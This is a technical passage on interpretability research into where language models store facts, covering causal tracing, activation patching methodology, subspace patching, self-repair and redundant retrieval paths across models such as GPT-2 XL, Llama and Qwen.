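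They then correct for neurons that recur across questions, which the paraphrase filter cannot do. They multiply each neuron's attribution score by log(C / (c + 1)), where C is the number of questions and c is the number for which the neuron exceeds the threshold. A neuron that appears for a few questions keeps most of its score, while the score of one that appears for nearly all of them falls close to zero. Search engines use a similar formula to give less weight to common words. Chen, Dejl and Toni also remove every neuron that appears for more than 30 percent of the questions. When they multiplied the output weights of these neurons by the model's output matrix, the top-ranked tokens were mostly function words, punctuation marks and the option letters themselves.

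To evaluate the method, they zeroed or doubled the selected neurons and divided the average change in probability on the target question by the change on unrelated questions. A ratio of 1 means that the neurons matter no more for the target question than for any other. On 552 school-level questions from six subjects, Dai and colleagues' method, adapted to multiple choice, had a ratio of 1.0 for both interventions, while the new method had 5.6 for zeroing and 4.4 for doubling. On 600 questions in six languages, the ratio for zeroing was 1.8 with Dai and colleagues' method and 36.0 with the new one.

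The value of 1.0 supports Balogh's concern in a much larger model. Without a correction for recurring neurons, attribution can select neurons that affect unrelated questions just as much as related ones. A method that excludes neurons with a role in many questions will naturally do well on a measure that penalizes effects on other questions, which makes the improvement less surprising. The method had more modest success in changing answers. Zeroing the neurons it selected turned 18.2 percent of answers on the subject questions from right to wrong or the reverse, compared with 3.8 percent for the adapted older method.

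Multiple choice also changes the task, because the prompt contains the correct answer and the model only has to recognize it and give its letter. A neuron that helps the model pick the right explanation of photosynthesis from four options may play no part when the model writes such an explanation unaided. The method therefore extends attribution to questions with long answers, but it does not show which neurons the model uses to write those answers.

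## Causal intervention: tracing facts through GPT-2 XL

A causal intervention changes an activation and measures the effect, which gradient attribution only estimates. In activation patching, a common form of intervention, the new value comes from another run of the same model. Meng and colleagues used a version called causal tracing to find which activations carry facts through GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They took the idea from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step.

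### The three runs

Causal tracing runs the model on one prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model completes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The standard deviation of the noise is three times that of the embeddings themselves. The rest of the prompt stays intact, so the model still has the words "is in downtown" but has lost much of the information about which landmark is meant.
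3. In the restored run, the noise is the same, but at one layer and one token position the experimenter overwrites the activation with its clean value. The later layers then compute the answer from this mixture.

Let P be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, P\* its probability in the corrupted run, and P_r its probability in the restored run. Then

total effect = P − P\*

indirect effect = P_r − P\*

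The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much of that probability is recovered by restoring one activation. Averaging each over many facts gives the average total effect and the average indirect effect.

In Hase and colleagues' Space Needle example, which used GPT-J, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. Suppose, with invented numbers from here on, that restoring the residual stream at "le" after layer 10 raises the probability to 0.601. The indirect effect is then 0.600, or 65 percent of the total. If restoring the stream at "The" in the same layer raises the probability to only 0.011, the indirect effect there is 0.010. Nine tokens and 28 layers give 252 such values, which map where restoring a clean activation helps.

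### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts. To make sure that GPT-2 XL could produce the facts, they had it continue prompts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the study, and kept the texts in which the correct object came before any other capitalized word. The correct answer still had an average probability of only 27.0 percent in the clean run. Noise reduced this to 8.47 percent, and they reported an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

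| Restored activations | Position | Peak layer | Average indirect effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 points | 47% |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 17 (centre) | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | not given | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Final token of the prompt | 32 (centre) | 8.0 points | 43% |

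Layers are numbered from 0. The shares need not add up to 100 percent, because the same information can pass through several of these sites on its way to the answer. (The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0 percent for the residual stream around layer 15. That would be an effect of about 6.5 points, which does not match the 8.7 in the main text.)

The strong effects at the final token were expected, because restoring the final-layer vector there always recovers the full clean probability. The new finding was the early site at the last subject token. Restoring the vector there brings back information about the subject alone, since the relation comes later in the prompt.

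From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP sublayers in the middle of the model take in a representation of the subject and output properties associated with it. In their account, these outputs add up in the residual stream at the last subject token, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP sublayers could store any given fact equally well.

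Some prompts differ from the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive activations were at "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" they were at "Mitsubishi". In both cases the earlier word already indicates the answer (Microsoft and Tokyo), so the last token of the name adds little information. In one prompt for which the model had low confidence, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing".

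Meng and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to the same prompts. The resulting maps were scattered and did not show the last subject token or the middle MLP sublayers as important. However, the maps plot the size of the integrated gradient for each whole vector and discard its sign, so the comparison doesn't test the neuron scores that Dai and colleagues used.

### Severing the MLP path

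Restoring the residual stream at an early layer could help because the restored vector already contains the information the later layers use, or because it gives the later MLP sublayers a clean input from which to retrieve the fact. To distinguish these explanations, Meng and colleagues repeated the restoration while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their values from the corrupted run. Any remaining effect must have bypassed those MLP sublayers.

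Severing the MLP path eliminated the effect of restoring the lowest layers, but restoring higher layers still worked almost as well as before. The MLP sublayers had therefore made their contribution somewhere between these layers, and the residual stream already contained it by the higher layers. Severing the attention path in the same way produced no such transition.

The severing test is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than the peak at layer 15 because it separates the effect of MLP sublayers from that of attention. The peak cannot show which earlier sublayers produced the useful information. However, the test freezes many MLP outputs at once, so it does not identify a specific layer. The frozen outputs also come from a noisy input, so they may add misleading information as well as withhold correct information.

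### Why ten layers at once

Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP or attention sublayer generally had a negligible effect. They concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten consecutive outputs at a time, from four layers below the plotted layer to five above it. The MLP peak at layer 17 therefore comes from restoring the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 22 together, about a fifth of the model's layers.

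Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, so the curve is smooth regardless of how individual layers' effects vary. If only layer 17 contributed, every window from layer 12 to layer 21 would include it, and the plot would show a plateau ten layers wide. If ten layers contributed equally, the plot would rise and fall gradually, peaking in the middle. The peak's location is therefore compatible with quite different contributions from individual layers and should not be taken as the location of a fact.

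### Enough to restore, or needed to answer

Restoring a site tests whether it is sufficient for the answer, and ablation tests whether it is necessary. For the second test, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend copying a corrupted activation into a clean run. The two tests can give opposite results, depending on how two components A and B work together:

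| Relation between A and B | Restore A in a corrupted run | Corrupt A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | The answer returns | The answer stays |
| Both are needed | The answer does not return | The answer is lost |

Causal tracing tests sufficiency only partially, since restoring the best single vector repairs less than half of the average damage. It can miss a component that works only together with another and give a high score to one that the model doesn't need. The severing test comes closer to testing necessity because it shows that restoring a vector in a low layer has no effect without the MLP sublayers above it. It does not show that a clean run would fail without those sublayers, because other components may compensate when some are disabled.

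Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to illustrate another way to misread restoration results. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words. Restoring that neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", because its clean value already reflects the earlier computation. Restoring only the head does not bring back "Prize" if "Peace" is still corrupted. Corrupting one component at a time would show that the head, the neuron and both words are all needed. Similarly, the clean MLP outputs in layers 13 to 22 depend on the clean outputs of layers 0 to 12, so restoring them does not show that the earlier layers were unimportant.

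According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), patching establishes only that changing a component shifts the model's output on average. Claiming that the component was necessary on a particular input requires asking what the model would have done on that input without it. The paper recommends patching in both directions as a practical step towards supporting such claims.

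### The same experiment in other models

Meng and colleagues found a similar early site in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers mattered more in those models than in GPT-2 XL. Later work on newer models has had mixed results.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 correctly completed facts. GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B had their strongest effects at the last subject token in early MLP sublayers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B the strongest effects were in early attention, sharply concentrated in the fourth layer. A DeepSeek model gave the same result, but it is a further-trained version of the Qwen model, so it adds little independent evidence.

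When Choe and colleagues severed the early attention sublayers in the two Qwen-based models, the effect of restoration barely fell. They took this to mean that severing had not suppressed attention strongly enough. But restoring these sublayers could also be sufficient, and severing them have little effect, if a second component can supply the same information, as in the first row of the table above. In a third test, they set the attention or MLP updates at the last subject token to zero over five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were related to the subject. Attention again mattered more than the MLP sublayers.

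*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an early MLP site and a late attention site in all four models it covers. Two of them, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Their early peaks were weaker and more spread out than those of the other two models, which generate text from left to right. One of the left-to-right models is a Qwen model, in which early attention had only a secondary effect. This conflicts with Choe and colleagues' ranking of attention above the MLP sublayers in Qwen. Both studies found that early attention plays some part in Qwen models, but how large a part may depend on the model's size or the details of the experiment.

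### Noise or a different subject

The choice of noise mattered a great deal. Meng and colleagues tried other kinds, such as noise with the same average and correlations as real embeddings, and found similar patterns with smaller effects. The noise had to be strong, because the model's answer hardly changed when the noise had the same standard deviation as the embeddings.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared corrupting the subject with noise to replacing it with another real subject, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They assembled 145 pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens and patched MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. The effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with a substituted subject.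 Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

Part of the difference may come from what each method removes. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum changes the city but keeps much else, including the fact that the subject is a famous European landmark. Noise removes all of this. Restoring a component that represents only that the subject is a landmark could therefore help recover the answer after noise but make no difference after a swap.

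Zhang and Nanda suspect another cause, that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. Their evidence comes from a different task, completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the end. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap of names, the heads behaved as usual, with the names' roles reversed. After noise, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that normally guide the name movers brought back the full preference for the right name after a swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

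They recommend substituting another subject whenever a suitable one exists, and using noise only when the tokens cannot be matched. They do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. Noise does not always give sharper peaks, however. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, substituting other numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than adding noise did.

The choice of substitute also determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that replacing "The Colosseum" with "The Louvre" identifies components that distinguish landmarks, while replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" identifies those that select the attribute. The experiment cannot detect components that behave the same in both the original and the altered prompt, however important they are, so a thorough experiment needs several kinds of substitution.

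### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured effects as changes in probability. Because of the softmax function, equal changes in a token's logit can produce very different changes in its probability. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.01, raising its logit by 3 takes the probability to 0.17, and raising it by another 3 takes it to 0.80, a gain about four times as large as the first. A site that produces a large change in the logit can therefore look disproportionately important compared with one that produces a moderate change.

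The alternative is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus that of a specific wrong answer, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 corresponds to the corrupted run and 1 to the clean run:

effect = (LD_restored − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

They used both measures to compare the last subject token with the middle subject tokens, summing the effects of the MLP outputs over all layers. The table gives the total at the last token divided by the total at the middle tokens.

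| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens had more effect than the last token. These totals cover all layers, so the effect could still peak at the last token in particular layers, but they make it doubtful that the model retrieves facts almost entirely there.

Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 Small has two attention heads that lower the score of the right name in the John and Mary task. After a swap, that name had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which did not reach Zhang and Nanda's detection threshold of two standard deviations from the mean. They detected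 both heads when they used logit difference.

Logit difference has the further advantage of ignoring anything that raises both answers equally, such as a head that promotes every city name. However, it depends on which wrong answer is chosen, and noise does not provide one. Lu and colleagues used it with noise in their mixture-of-experts study by choosing a false answer for each fact.

### The effect of the window

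Restoring several layers together can make a weak peak look strong. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a whole window of layers with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. Under Meng and colleagues' conditions, which corrupt the input with noise and measure the effect in probability, the peak for the whole window was 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a fairly weak peak at layer 15.

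There are several possible reasons why restoring a window of layers together has a larger effect than the sum of restoring each layer alone. The layers may do something together that none can do alone. Restoring all of them also prevents the later ones from responding to corrupted input and adding errors of their own. The softmax also contributes. Suppose the corrupted probability is 8.5 percent and each of ten layers adds 0.1 to the logit of the correct answer. Restoring any one layer raises the probability by 0.8 points, or 8.1 points when summed over the ten, while restoring them all together raises it by 11.7 points, 1.44 times as much. The softmax cannot be the whole explanation, since Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20 percent whichever measure they used.

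They advise restoring single layers first, and restoring windows of layers only if the individual effects are too small to detect. A window result must then be reported as the joint effect of all its layers.

### Activations that never occur normally

The restored run is unnatural even with a well-chosen substitute. If the vector at "Tower" comes from the Eiffel Tower prompt while the neighbouring positions still represent the Colosseum, later layers receive a combination that no ordinary text would produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a clean activation may be incompatible with its corrupted surroundings. The book suggests safeguards such as ablation, new families of prompts and control experiments that patch in unrelated states.

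*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their normal range. Its constructed examples show two ways this can mislead experimenters. The unusual activation may trigger a pathway that the network does not normally use, yet still produce the predicted output. It may also change the network's behaviour in ways that the experiment's prompts do not reveal. The paper proposes an extra training objective that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones, which suits methods that learn which part of an activation to replace. Causal tracing has nothing to train, so the practical remedies there are better substitutes and controls.

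### Learned directions and dormant pathways

Replacing a whole MLP activation is a blunt intervention, because the vector may represent many features at once. Researchers therefore also patch a single direction within it. If v is a vector of length 1, and a_A and a_B are the activations for prompts A and B, the patched activation is

a_patched = a_B + (v · a_A − v · a_B) v

This sets B's activation along v to A's value and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Distributed alignment search finds v by training it until patching has the desired effect on the output.

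Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a direction can change the answer without representing anything the model normally uses. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. We can patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two units. This changes the hidden activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. That is exactly the output for an input of 5, although the patch leaves the third unit untouched. The patch uses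 the variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

This can easily happen in real MLP sublayers. In GPT-2 Small, a sublayer turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one such sublayer to control which of the two names the model favours in the John and Mary task. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by logit difference, by 46.7 percent. After they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5 percent. Patching the whole MLP activation strengthened the preference by 8 percent. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, or 127.5 percent after a similar correction.

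The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the disconnected part of the direction, or patching the full MLP activation instead, eliminated the effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", arguing that features spread across many neurons will normally overlap with directions that have no effect on the output. They also object that the test used to expose misleading directions would reject good ones. In the three-unit network, they took the direction for the third unit, which everyone agrees is the right one, and removed its disconnected part. This leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 with it raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20 percent of the full effect.

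This calculation uses the shortened vector without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues rescale the vector to length 1 before patching along it, which gives an output of 5, the full effect. Rescaling therefore does not increase the loss, contrary to a footnote in the reply. However, the example does not vindicate the test. Because the network has a single output, removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves the same direction, so the misleading direction also passes. The three-unit network illustrates the problem but is too small to show whether the test can detect it.

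Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments on language models are stronger. The MLP direction in the John and Mary task changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a large percentage change in the logit difference can correspond to a small change in the model's output. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone, but the model's answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a shift of about half is large for one component, because several components usually share such a task. In the experiment on facts, they had trained and tested each direction on a single pair. Such a direction may only encode "give the other prompt's answer", and there is no evidence that it would work for a third landmark.

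The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP sublayer could contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel out, but they consider this unlikely for two reasons. Their argument implies that such directions exist in every MLP sublayer between two communicating components, and they found an even more effective direction after replacing the sublayer's weights with random numbers. The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a successful patch reveals something the sublayer learned.

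The two groups' results are close in practice. Wu and colleagues also found that intervening on a direction in the residual stream changed the output name as intended in 70 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for a direction in the MLP sublayer. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because every update at a position passes through it, and checking any direction by more than its effect on the output. Causal tracing avoids this particular problem because it restores whole activations. But a rank-one edit, which changes an MLP sublayer's weights to insert a new fact, can work through the same kind of dormant pathway.

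## More than one path to the same fact

Language models often have several ways to compute an answer, and after one component is ablated, later components can partly compensate. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important component look unimportant.

### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair on 1,209 CounterFact prompts in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared the direct and total effects of each attention and MLP sublayer at the final token of the prompt. The direct effect is the amount the sublayer's output adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when they replaced the sublayer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt and recomputed all later layers.

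For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the sublayer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use it. But when McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention sublayer in layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 promoted the answer more strongly than before. They named this the hydra effect. Late MLP sublayers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. The two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

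Earlier work attributed such backups to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so its backups must have another cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. They define it as

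self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. A fixed factor therefore cannot correct ablation results.

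Some of the repair does not involve any other component. Before applying the output matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the length of the vector. Removing a head that pointed in the same direction as the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′, and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

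Suppose the logit was 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the lost contribution subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30 percent of the self-repair they measured.

### Backups and counterweights

The rest of the repair could come from two kinds of component. A backup supplies the answer from another source once the usual component is removed. A counterweight always opposes the usual component's effect, but does so less when that effect is weaker. Only a backup would be evidence that the model has a second path to the answer.

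Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied backup heads in the John and Mary task. GPT-2 Small normally favours the right name by a logit difference of 2.57. Ablating the three main name-mover heads changes that difference by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensate. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

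They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing. No score based on these three quantities, including gradient attribution and ordinary ablation, can tell the two apart. They instead ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score from the intact model. The figure fell to 40 percent when they first removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the experimenter has to know the main components beforehand.

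Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups are really counterweights. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied these neurons gradually, from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value for a matching statement with the opposite verdict (λ = −1). They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict, and fitted a line:

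contribution = own + γ · λ

A backup that switches on only when the core fails would give a flat line with a bend, whereas a counterweight gives a straight line with a negative slope γ. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the units and was negative for 52 of these. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted results at two intermediate settings fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda had estimated for single heads.

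These results show that counterweights exist, but they don't rule out backups. Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and judging a statement is a different task from recalling a fact. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. Removing ten retrieval heads one at a time increased the contribution of backup heads, while heads that normally suppress the predicted token lost almost all of their effect. Self-repair alone therefore doesn't show that a model stores a fact in two places.

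### Which layers have to process the subject

The self-repair experiments mostly concern components that write the answer at the final token. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for alternative paths at the subject's tokens. They asked which layers must process a subject before the model can answer, and whether other layers could do the same job. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly with a single token.

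One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They paired it with the same sentence about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". The method has two operations:

- **Lock** takes the vectors at the subject's tokens after a certain layer and feeds them unchanged into every higher layer. The subject gets no further processing, but the other tokens still pass through all the layers.
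- **Isolate** tests whether a short list of layers can do the work without the others. With layers 4 and 8, for example, layer 4 receives Merkel's original embeddings directly, and layer 8 receives the output of layer 4. The skipped layers receive activations from the Gates prompt, so any later token that reads from them gets information about the wrong person.

The search first finds the lowest layer at which locking preserves the answer. In the example this is layer 9, which becomes the upper limit. The search then feeds the embeddings directly into the highest layer that still leads to "German". Jumping to layer 5 produces "English", but jumping to layer 4 works, so layer 4 becomes the first step of the path. From there, the highest layer that works is layer 8. The search continues until the subject needs no more processing or the path reaches the limit. The search is greedy, meaning it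 makes the longest possible jump at each step without checking whether a shorter one would lead to a better path.

To look for other paths, Hochman and colleagues removed the upper limit on the jumps and ran the search again, so the jumps could go as far up the model as the answer allowed.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer at which locking first works | 4.61 | 7.97 |
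| Average path length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer at which alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The path length includes the embedding as a step, so the average path has about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. Two thirds of the paths in Llama skip no layers, so the word "non-contiguous" in the title suits Qwen much better. The figures for alternative paths include every path that differs from the original, even if the two share some layers, though the alternatives were typically much deeper. The beginning of the original path could also be joined to the end of the alternative for 35.4 percent of prompts in Llama and 32.8 percent in Qwen.

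These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one layer retrieves the fact. Hochman and colleagues go further and conclude that the fact is stored across several layers. That doesn't follow directly because, as they acknowledge, a necessary layer may only convert the subject's vectors into a form that a later layer can use. They also tested whole layers, so the results do not separate the effects of attention from those of the MLP sublayers.

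The last layer of a path is not a complete store of the answer either. When Hochman and colleagues kept the path but replaced the subject's vectors above it with those for Gates, the model failed in more than 94 percent of cases, so the vectors at the end of the path are important. But when they kept only those vectors, feeding them into all the higher layers and using Gates's activations in all the lower ones, the model still failed for 44.5 percent of the original paths in Llama and 56.1 percent in Qwen. The computation at later tokens may depend on information about Merkel from the earlier steps of the path, or the information about Gates in the lower layers may interfere with it.

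The study has other limits, which Hochman and colleagues discuss:

- The search is greedy and uses only two upper limits, so it probably misses many paths. They regard their figures as a lower bound on the model's redundancy.
- The depth of the alternative paths depends on the type of corruption. In a second version of the experiment, the skipped layers received vectors from the path instead of information about Gates. The average path lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama, and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suspect that conflicting information about Gates forces the model to compute the answer earlier.
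- The model may not use the alternative paths in normal runs. They could be remnants of training that only an intervention brings into play.

The last point is especially important because the alternative search often feeds nearly unprocessed embeddings into layers that don't normally receive them. A successful search shows that those layers can help produce the answer from such inputs, but not that they do so when the model runs normally.

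Locking also leaves it unclear where the answer comes from. When the subject's vectors are fixed after layer 5, the final token still passes through all 32 layers of Llama. Those layers could retrieve "German" from their own weights if the subject's vectors identify Merkel. The test would give the same result whether the vectors contained Merkel's language or only her identity. Hochman and colleagues tried to read the subject's full name from the vectors along each path, but succeeded for only 12.9 percent of original paths in Llama and 9.1 percent in Qwen. This is some evidence against the vectors containing only her identity, but the identity could be present in a form that their readout missed.

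### Moving weights instead of activations

*Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces dynamic weight grafting, a method that can distinguish retrieval at the subject from retrieval at the final token, at least for newly learned facts. A later version of the paper, presented at ICLR, is titled *Dynamic Weight Grafting*.

The method needs two copies of a model: the original and one that has had further training, or fine-tuning, on new facts. While the original processes a prompt one token at a time, the experimenter swaps in weights from the fine-tuned copy for chosen tokens and components. For component *c* at token *t*, the rule is

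weights = original if γ_c(t) = 0, fine-tuned if γ_c(t) = 1

Patching a vector in the residual stream overwrites everything earlier layers added to it. Grafting keeps those earlier contributions and changes only what the chosen component adds next. It also tests weights directly, so researchers don't have to infer claims about weights from results about activations, as they usually do.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 1.1 2B on 1,000 invented films with real actors. In one, Sarah Alexander starred alongside Annette O'Toole. They tested these facts with prompts like "Sarah Alexander starred in a movie with", and counted a response as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely tokens.

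Using fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the final token restored all or nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere except those two places left performance close to zero. Nief and colleagues describe two pathways:

- In **enrichment**, the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star while the model processes the first actor's name. The original weights at the final token can then extract it.
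- In **recall**, the original weights process the name, so its vectors contain nothing about the new film. The fine-tuned weights at the final token supply the co-star.

Both pathways together worked best, but either alone was enough for some facts. Recall alone succeeded for 53 percent of facts in Gemma, compared with 100 percent for the fully fine-tuned model, and enrichment alone succeeded for 28 percent in GPT-2 XL. Recall was generally much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. The final token can therefore retrieve a fact that is absent from the subject's vectors, a possibility that locking cannot rule out.

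Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A starred with B" tends to fail when asked about B, to find which weights perform recall. They trained one model on a single direction and another on both, then moved weights from the second into the first at the final token. In Gemma and Llama, most of the ability came from the MLP sublayers in the last quarter of the model together with the output matrices of attention, which form part of W_OV. Leaving out the attention matrices reduced accuracy by 29 percent in Gemma and 41 percent in Llama, so even in these late layers the new facts did not depend on the MLP sublayers alone.

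It is unclear how far this applies to facts a model learned in its original training. The fine-tuning used a few fixed templates, repeated over ten passes through the data. With a lower learning rate and ordinary text mixed in, each pathway was weaker on its own. Counting the top five tokens is also generous, and Nief and colleagues found each pathway alone weaker under stricter scoring.

### Differences between model families

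Part of the redundancy may depend on the type of model. The contrast that Choe and colleagues found between GPT-2 XL and a small Qwen model is less clear across all 17 of their models. The table compares two tests at the last subject token, one that restores clean activations and one that sets a sublayer's updates to zero.

| Family | Strongest effects when restored | Largest loss when set to zero |
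|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-J | Early MLP, plus early attention in GPT-2 Large | Early MLP in most models |
| Llama | Early MLP | Early MLP in 3.2 1B and 3.1 8B, early attention in 3.2 3B |
| Qwen 2.5 | Early attention and early MLP | Early attention in most models |
| DeepSeek models based on Qwen | Early attention and early MLP | Early attention in 1.5B, both in 14B, inconsistent in 7B |
| DeepSeek model based on Llama | Early MLP | Early MLP |

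The DeepSeek models generally show the same pattern as the models they were built from, which suggests that the pattern arises in the original training and survives later training. However, the groups do not match those of Nief and colleagues. In causal tracing, Llama follows the GPT pattern at the subject, as GPT-2 XL does, but it resembles Gemma rather than GPT-2 XL in its ability to recall a new fact at the final token.

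Early attention also does not seem to replace the MLP sublayers in Qwen. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing the attention layers with the most concentrated effects reduced the effect of restoration by only 8.3 percent, whereas severing the equivalent MLP layers reduced it by 83.6 percent. In GPT-2 XL, severing the MLP layers reduced it by 69.5 percent. By this measure, Qwen relies on its MLP sublayers at least as much as GPT-2 XL does.

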